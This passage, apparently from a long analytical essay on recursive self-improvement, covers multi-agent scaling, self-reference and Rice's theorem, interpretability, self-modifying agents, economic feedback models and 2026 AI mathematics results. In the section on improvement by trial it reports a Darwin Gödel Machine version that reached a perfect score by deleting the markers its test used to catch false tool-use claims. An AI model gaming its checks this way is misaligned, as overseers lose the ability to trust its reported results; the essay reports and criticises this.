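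*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairer comparison, in which teams and single agents had the same tools and the same token limit across 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. On questions about company finances, where agents can look into revenue, costs and competitors separately, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On planning tasks in the game *Minecraft*, where each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did between 39 and 70 per cent worse than one agent. Messages between agents used up tokens that a single agent could have used for planning. Errors multiplied about 17 times in teams whose members worked without seeing each other's results, compared with about 4 times in teams with a coordinator to check them. Using a team also tended to stop helping once a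 single agent could already do a task nearly half the time.

These are percentages of scores that were often low, and the models have improved since. But the pattern fits Amdahl's law, with added communication overhead that the law leaves out. Human organisations have the same trouble. A team of copies benefits from shared background knowledge, but a coordinator that is a copy of the workers may overlook the mistakes they make.

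Software offers some of the best conditions for parallel work. Genewein and colleagues mention Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In 2026, AI made it possible to translate Bun's 500,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. A programmer who translated 500 lines a day would need 1,000 working days. At 10 tokens a line, a single copy of an AI producing 100 tokens a second could write that much code in about 14 hours. The harder part of such a job is making all the lines work together.

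A translation like this suits copies unusually well. The old program defines what each part of the new one should do, so different copies can take different files without agreeing on a design first. Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code, and anyone can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. An agent that makes a mistake can find out within minutes and go back to the last version that worked. If 500,000 copies were instead trying to find out how cells age, they would have no old program to compare their answers with.

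## Does being software make a mind easier to understand and improve?

Premise 5 is that programmers, or the program itself, can inspect a program and change it. This combines three claims: that someone can read a digital mind, understand it by reading it, and improve it. All software is readable in the sense that every bit of it can be inspected. Understanding it is harder, and researchers still understand very little of what happens inside neural networks. Developers have still improved these networks greatly, because they can try a change and keep it if it works, without knowing why it works.

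### Programs that use their own text

A program can hold a complete description of itself without containing an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. This follows from the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. The theorem states that for any task a program can carry out on a text, such as counting its letters or searching it for mistakes, some program carries out that task on its own text.

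An English instruction can do something similar:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this writes out the whole instruction again. The words appear once as an order to follow and once as material to copy, so the description doesn't have to contain itself. Kleene's construction uses the same trick. Let Q be a task that takes a text and some further input, y:

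1. For any program x that takes two inputs, let s(x) be the program that runs x with x's own text as the first input. Turning x into s(x) is a simple piece of editing.
2. Write a program R that takes inputs x and y, works out s(x), and then carries out Q on s(x) and y.
3. Let P be s(R). Given an input y, P runs R on R's own text and y.
4. R therefore carries out Q on s(R) and y. But s(R) is P, so P has carried out Q on its own text.

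In practice, a program can usually read its own text by opening the file that contains it. The theorem shows that a program can obtain this text without paradox, even if it has no file to open. People cannot read their own brains in this way.

Reading software is already useful when the software is ordinary code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a version of Claude that reviews every proposed change to the company's software. Engineers tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

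### What Rice's theorem forbids

A program's text settles what the program will do, but no general method can work out the behaviour from the text. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of behaviour, meaning properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Unless all programs have the property or none do, no checker can tell for every program whether it has it. Kleene's theorem gives a short proof. Call the property "safe", though any other would do:

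1. Suppose that a checker D always gives the right answer. Choose one safe program, A, and one unsafe program, B.
2. Write a program P that obtains its own text and runs D on it.
3. If D's answer is "safe", P goes on to do exactly what B does. If the answer is "unsafe", P does exactly what A does.
4. D is wrong about P in both cases, so no such checker exists.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that Rice's theorem rules out a method of checking behaviour that works for every program, but still allows particular programs to be checked correctly. Programmers have proved that certain compilers and operating-system kernels meet their specifications, partly by writing them in a way that made proof possible. An AI could likewise limit itself to building successors that it can check.

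Rice's theorem also doesn't cover properties of how a program works, such as its speed. Adding a pointless loop makes a program slower without changing its output. Fox uses this point to dispute a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that no method can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. He thinks intelligence requires reasonable speed, since ChatGPT would have impressed few people if each reply had taken a year. If so, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to intelligence. That would mean nobody has proved a general test for intelligence impossible, but it wouldn't show that one exists.

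The practical obstacle to testing a neural network exhaustively is the number of possible inputs. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so a single step always finishes and the halting problem doesn't arise. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try.

Sotala discusses a more ambitious idea from Yudkowsky, a "codic cortex". The human visual system recognises a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light. A digital mind could have a new sense that perceives code in a similar way, so that two very different programs for the same calculation would look the same to it. Rice's theorem implies that no such sense could be right about every pair of programs, but it could still be useful, as human vision is despite its mistakes.

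### Readable weights and obscure networks

The code that runs a language model is short, and programmers understand it well. It mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers. Nearly everything that distinguishes a good model from a useless one is in the weights, which nobody wrote. A summary of the weights that preserved everything the model can do would probably have to be long, because Legg's theorem shows that powerful predictors are complex.

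In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how well researchers can understand a system when they have complete access to it. They ran three video games on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers with about 3,500 transistors, and studied the chip as neuroscientists study brains. For example, they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a researcher might examine the effects of damage to different parts of a brain.

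Some transistors were essential for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other games. Each does a tiny job, such as part of an addition, that only this game happened to need, so the result doesn't show that these transistors are for *Donkey Kong*. The other methods also found many patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording had better data than any neuroscientist has ever had about a brain, so a lack of data can't explain the failure.

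Engineers do understand the 6502, but they have its design, which divides the chip into parts with known purposes. A trained network has no such design. Researchers who study one still have some advantages over neuroscientists, since they can record every number inside it, change any of them, and rerun it on exactly the same input.

Interpretability researchers use these advantages to work out what happens inside networks. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to break the activity down into "features" that are easier to recognise. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic traced how features affect one another in a Claude model. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin".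 When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model had first identified the state and not just memorised the answer.

The same work shows why a model can't simply report how it works. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had presumably picked this up from texts about arithmetic. Giving such a model a file of its own weights wouldn't by itself tell it how it works, just as a list of synapses wouldn't tell a person how they think.

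The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tested, and even then it captured only part of the computation. Understanding how the model processed one short prompt could take hours. Researchers can also edit what they find. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began mentioning the bridge in almost every conversation. This is far more control than anyone has over a human thought, but it didn't make the model more intelligent. To increase its intelligence deliberately, researchers would have to know which changes to the weights improve reasoning, and interpretability research is still far from showing this.

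Sotala expected uploads to be hard to modify because they would copy a brain that nobody fully understood. He thought an AGI might be easier to modify, because its designers could make it easy to understand and it might read its own design documents. Today's neural networks are artificial, but they are more like his uploads in this respect, because nobody fully understands them.

### Improvement by proof

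A cautious way for a program to improve itself is to make a change only after proving that it will help. In 2003, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that does this, which he called a Gödel machine. One part of it works on the current task while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and goal. The machine rewrites itself only after finding a proof that switching to the new code now will serve the goal better than keeping the old code and continuing to search. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

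This works well in principle for some improvements. A machine that sorts lists by a slow method might prove that a faster method always gives the same result in fewer steps, and then adopt it. But it is hard to see what axioms would prove that a model will get better at chemistry if it trains on more textbooks, because that depends on facts about the textbooks, the training and the world. Legg's second theorem, on the limits of proof for very general predictors, is another reason not to expect much from this approach.

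Gödel's incompleteness theorems also limit what a machine can prove about its successor. Suppose a machine could hand control to a successor that acts on whatever it can prove from the same axioms. To approve the successor on general grounds, the machine would have to prove that everything provable from those axioms is true. This would also prove that the axioms are consistent, which a consistent system of this kind can't do. The obstacle matters most for a machine that acts only on proof, and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares have studied ways around it. Chalmers mentions Gödel machines as a theoretical example of a system that could improve itself without first reaching human-level intelligence, but adds that nobody had yet built one and that the practical obstacles were large.

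### Improvement by trial

Developers improve AI by making a change, measuring the result and keeping what works, without waiting for proof that a change will help. An AI can propose the changes instead, as long as a computer can score the results.

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. It also made a routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their total training time by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken up only about 5 per cent of that time. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a real but very small case of a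 model helping to speed up the training of its successors.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent edits its own program, and the new version attempts a set of coding problems. The system keeps an archive that includes some weaker versions, because these may lead to better ones later. Over 80 rounds, the score on problems from the SWE-bench test rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

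The Darwin Gödel Machine left its language model's weights unchanged. Its gains came from changes such as better file-editing tools and a step that compares several attempted solutions. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) warns that "self-improvement" covers very different things, including models that revise a single answer, models that train on their own output, and agents that rewrite their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine is of the last kind. It improved how an agent uses a model, and the model's own abilities presumably limit how far this can go.

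Improvement by trial depends on the quality of the test. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims. This resembles what Sotala calls wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that a modified system counts as the same system only if something stays fixed during the modification, and that a system that can rewrite its own evaluators may leave nothing fixed. Designers can keep the tests out of the system's reach, but then it can no longer modify everything about itself.

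Anthropic gives two examples of what newer models can do when the goal is easy to measure. In one, it asks each new model it releases to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The comparison would be more informative if it also gave the speedup such a researcher could reach in a month.

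The other example is closer to real research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 per cent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed the experiments themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that the company sells.

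### Extendible methods

None of these systems needed a theory of how the underlying model thinks. Chalmers's argument for expecting AI beyond the human level doesn't require one either. It depends on whether the method that produces human-level AI is extendible. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people who get better at reproducing don't have cleverer children. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all seem extendible to him, since programmers can nearly always improve a program, a learning algorithm or a process of selection. If a method that isn't extendible produced human-level AI first, he thinks it would help people find one that is. For example, emulated brains on fast hardware could do the research.

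Developers have already improved machine learning many times. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of about 3 a year, mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Sotala cites an earlier example, a standard production planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

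The weak point in Chalmers's argument is the word "extendible". An extendible method is by definition easy to improve, so the conclusion that it will lead to superhuman AI follows almost automatically. The hard part is showing that the method will still be extendible when it reaches the human level. Past improvement below that level is good evidence for this but doesn't prove it. Learning from human writing, for instance, might become less productive once a model has learned most of what the writers knew. Chalmers finds it implausible that intelligence runs out at exactly the human level, and equally implausible that people's ability to create intelligence does. The success of AlphaZero, which learned without human games, supports him at least for tasks with a clear score.

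### Diminishing returns

Going from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence takes a series of improvements. Each gain in ability must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to build better systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Suppose a 10 per cent increase in intelligence allows a further 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The increases would continue indefinitely but total only about 21 per cent.

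He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. Turing was not enormously more intelligent than an average person, yet he helped to invent the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might therefore lead to a next generation that is much more than 10 per cent better. But Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing had yet to be discovered, which makes the example less convincing. Someone equally gifted who joined a chip company today would probably make a much smaller difference.

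Economists have measured this effect in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper also mentions a model that compares AI research to apple-picking, in which an automated system soon makes the easy improvements and then slows down.

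Whether returns diminish also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that if an argument for an intelligence explosion works with one measure, it almost certainly fails with another, perhaps a logarithmic one. If a score doubles with each generation, for example, its logarithm rises by only a fixed amount each time. A useful test of diminishing returns must therefore give the same answer on any scale.

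### Does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues offer a test of this kind. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, people use it in incompatible ways. Some mean any contribution by AI to better AI. Others mean growth that is faster than exponential, or AI development without any people. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead when AI progress would keep getting faster without more human researchers or more chips. In their model, this happens when

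return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Changing the scale of the index would change two of the factors but not their product. Their rough values are as follows:

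- **Return to research.** Research effort has approximately tripled each year, and so has algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a given level of capability takes less computing to reach. The return is therefore about 1.
- **Effect of better algorithms on AI.** Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's ECI score.
- **Effect of better AI on research.** There is almost no direct evidence, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

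For the product to exceed 1, those 7 points would have to triple research effort again. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15 per cent increase in research productivity per point (about 17 per cent if compounded). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

They then estimate the effect so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gave engineers no clear benefit. Models have since gained 16 points. In a poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent claimed to produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. A fourfold increase over 16 points is growth of 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold.

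A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If its strength is s, an advance of size 1 leads to a further advance of size s, then one of size s², and so on, for a total of 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s). The table uses this formula to show how much faster the loop would eventually make progress. The calculation, which isn't in the paper, assumes that the number of researchers and chips used for research keeps growing as before, and that models improve only through better algorithms.

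| Extra research productivity per ECI point | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 9% | 0.6 | 2.4 times |
| 12% | 0.8 | 4.5 times |
| 14% | 0.9 | 11 times |
| More than about 15% | More than 1 | Keeps accelerating |

The 9 per cent is probably too high. Anthropic believes its staff overestimated the benefit. Research also needs more than researchers' work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a third is also the right weight for researchers' work, making researchers 4 times as productive multiplies total research effort by only the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. The 9 per cent then falls to 3 per cent a point, and the loop makes little difference.

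However, the effect seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. The METR note calls the calculation "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The table shows that a fairly small increase in the effect would matter a great deal if the true figure were already close to the threshold.

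### Where the loop might stall

Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from routine work, in which people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Claude already does much of this work. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software, and the typical engineer now adds about 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If people have to review the code, their reading speed will eventually limit the whole process.

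People still choose which problems to work on and decide which results to trust. To find out whether Claude is getting better at this, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked several models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, five months later, the figure was 64 per cent. That improvement is more informative than either figure. The researcher had chosen badly in every case and the judge was a Claude model, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

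Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress can speed up for a while and then stall. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two equally expensive parts of training, the total cost can never fall by more than half. Some parts also have a natural limit. If a piece of code already runs at half the hardware's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. The 52-fold speed-up was possible only because the original code was at least 52 times slower than it needed to be, so we can infer little from it about code that experts have already spent years improving.

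The shortage of chips for experiments, one of the obstacles Forethought identified, could be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a product. Some improvements in algorithms also help mainly in very large training runs, so they would be less useful if computing stopped growing. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that friction of this sort will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, and that more of the work will be repetition as a company adds agents and chips. This is plausible, but neither the essay nor Anthropic, which thinks a stall is unlikely, offers a measurement that would settle the matter.

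Progress could also accelerate in only some tasks. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, which include making algorithms more efficient and much of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in tasks like these than in everything people do. Their loop requires only the abilities useful for AI research. A system could improve rapidly in those while improving slowly at, say, running a hospital, and it would then fall short of superintelligence as this argument defines it. It might still discover a better way of learning that helped with everything else.

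Premise 5 doesn't require the feedback loop to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and finds that progress can be rapid even when the feedback is too weak to amplify itself. As long as people keep adding researchers and chips, AI can continue to improve with only modest help from earlier AI. In the same model, self-amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up, and companies that share their improvements can reach it together even if none would alone. Measurements at a single company, such as Anthropic, could therefore miss the start of self-amplification.

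## Do the AI systems of 2026 exceed humans, and through which advantages?

AI systems have beaten the best humans at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016. In 2026 they also settled mathematical questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades, and were more persuasive than expert humans. But they remain unreliable at open-ended research and at learning from experience. It is often hard to tell which advantage produced a success, because companies usually combine a better model, more copies and more computing time, and seldom publish what each contributed.

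### Chess and Go

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Mordecki (2026) notes in *Hostages* that no computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under tournament conditions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. It judged individual positions much more crudely than Kasparov did, so its advantage was almost entirely speed.

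Go has too many possible moves for this approach. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and searched mainly those. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. In 2017 DeepMind rated the whole program at 5,185 and its network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, at 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. At that gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the whole program. The network alone was probably weaker than the best professionals, so the program needed its search to beat them.

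The network had also acquired its skill through speed. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At ten games a day, a person would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program searched ahead before each move, and training adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search selected. Fast search during training therefore gave the network better judgement afterwards, which means that speed can produce quality, at least in Go.

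The rules of Go also determine who has won every game, but most human work has no rules that settle whether it succeeded. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that AlphaZero improved only within a framework that people had designed for it. Mathematics is a useful next case because a computer can check many of its answers, although, unlike in Go, nobody can list all the possible moves.

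### Tests with known answers

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, it then solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the corrections dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Still, faulty problems alone can't explain such a large rise. Few mathematicians working alone could match GPT-6 Astra's score, because the problems come from many specialities. Wide knowledge probably helped the model, but the score doesn't show how much.

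Landgrebe and Smith argue that results like these are weak evidence of intelligence because benchmarks are often contaminated, with the questions or answers included in the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming faults for models to repair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that is harder to contaminate, leading models scored about 23 per cent at its release, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks are also longer and harder.

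They also criticise Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result, which was partly due to luck.

These are good reasons to distrust a high score on a public test. But flawed tests can also make models look worse than they are, as when some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct repairs. Contamination also can't explain a correct solution to a previously unsolved problem, because there was no answer to memorise.

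### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

A problem that looks unsolved may already have an answer in the literature. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to a report on the technology forum SoylentNews, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. This was useful, but GPT-5's advantage was wide reading rather than original reasoning.

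Adamczewski and Bloom describe a stricter test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. In the first runs, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent.

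Outside these runs, anyone can work on the problems with any model and any amount of money. By late October 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 as solved. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the successes, because every solution appeared after the latest published cutoff for the tested models' training data.

The 17 include every solution anyone has found, with or without AI, and some may have come from newer models, so the difference between 2 and 17 can't be attributed entirely to extra attempts and money. The fixed-budget runs are better evidence of reliability because they include failures. Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, yet it failed on 66 of these 68 problems.

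OpenAI had announced a more impressive set of results on 1 August, when an internal version of Astra made progress on ten problems in fields ranging from coding theory to group theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. At that price, the model can't have made an enormous number of attempts at each problem. But the programmer Simon Willison noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

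The choice of question may also have mattered. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a report that two models already on the market proved one of the ten results in ordinary chat sessions after the announcement. By then, however, people knew that an AI could solve the problem, which is a valuable hint.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

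The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For decades mathematicians asked whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the breakdown can happen.

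*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) summarises the theorem as saying that, for any viscosity, some smooth force acting within a limited region can drive a fluid from rest to a breakdown while the fluid's energy stays finite. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people have in mind the version without one, which is still open.

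OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of agents, all running an unreleased model more capable than Astra, began work on several famous problems on 1 September. One group of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a breakdown in the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof, and Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

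The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each produced about 41 tokens a second, which is an ordinary speed for a language model. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens for a person's working day, the total equals about 2,200 years of one person's full-time thought. Copying allowed that much work to be done in less than four days.

Copying may not have been the main cause. The model was new, and OpenAI replaced it during the work with a version that had been trained further. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and people decided which problem deserved the most effort. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to test 10,000 agents running an older model and far fewer agents running the new one on the same problem. It has published no such comparison. The Euler result suggests that the model itself mattered a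 great deal, since about a hundredth as many agents were enough.

The agents also benefited from earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for producing breakdowns with a less smooth force. In August, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used AI models to extend this method to smooth forces in the Euler equations. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on his and Alpöge's unpublished work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

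The theorem is probably correct, because Lean has checked a proof of it. The written proof is less certain. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that it differs from the Lean proof. The written proof controls one quantity with four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean proof needs five, so its estimate is weaker. Another estimate differs in both its bound and its argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean check doesn't show the written proof to be right, not that the written proof is wrong. Clay's rules require two years of publication and general acceptance by mathematicians before it can consider a prize. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim one.

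### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. They came from an evaluation of an unreleased model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family corresponds to one problem, about 9 per cent of the problems led to a result that OpenAI thought worth publishing. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most powerful version of OpenAI's chatbot.

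The small amount of computing used per result suggests that the model's ability mattered more here than cooperation among thousands of agents. Copying the model still made it practical to try 4,000 problems, far more than any mathematician could attempt. OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

Verification has been slow. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it corrected fourteen others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a proof in Lean, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*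 (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which its model failed.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives some support to Sutherland's view. OSVerify, a proof-checking system that runs on leading AI models, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

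A Lean proof also solves the original problem only if the problem was translated into Lean correctly. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 published theorems that researchers translated by hand and then reviewed. AI models later found mistakes in 11 of the translations. Someone therefore has to check that each Lean statement matches the original problem, even if nobody has to check the proof.

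Solving problems is only part of mathematics. Klainerman compares Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman doubts that AI can invent concepts like Galois's. Mordecki agrees that new theories still seem beyond AI, but thinks AI will probably develop them eventually.

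### Long tasks and persuasion

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how much work a model can do unaided. METR gives models a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

| Model | Released or tested | 50 per cent time horizon |
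|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first two figures come from METR's January 2026 table. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which barely changes the trend.

METR now considers any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few sufficiently long tasks. It estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures and finding the task length at which the success rate falls to half. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and a few successes or failures can change the estimate greatly. This limit on measurement doesn't mean that progress has stopped.

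A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model works for 16 hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two working days. The tasks have clear goals and need little knowledge of a particular organisation. A longer horizon also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better weights, because newer models often use more tokens on a task too.

Success in persuasion, unlike in mathematics, depends on how people react. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is strong evidence that AI can exceed experts at a social task, though one experiment in short-term persuasion doesn't show that it can lead a political party or keep a customer's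 trust for years.

Recalling more and writing faster may explain much of chatbots' advantage in persuasion. In earlier experiments, Hackenburg and other researchers found that chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and that the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. A human debater can't recall and present so many claims so quickly, even with a better understanding of the audience.

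### Where the systems fall short

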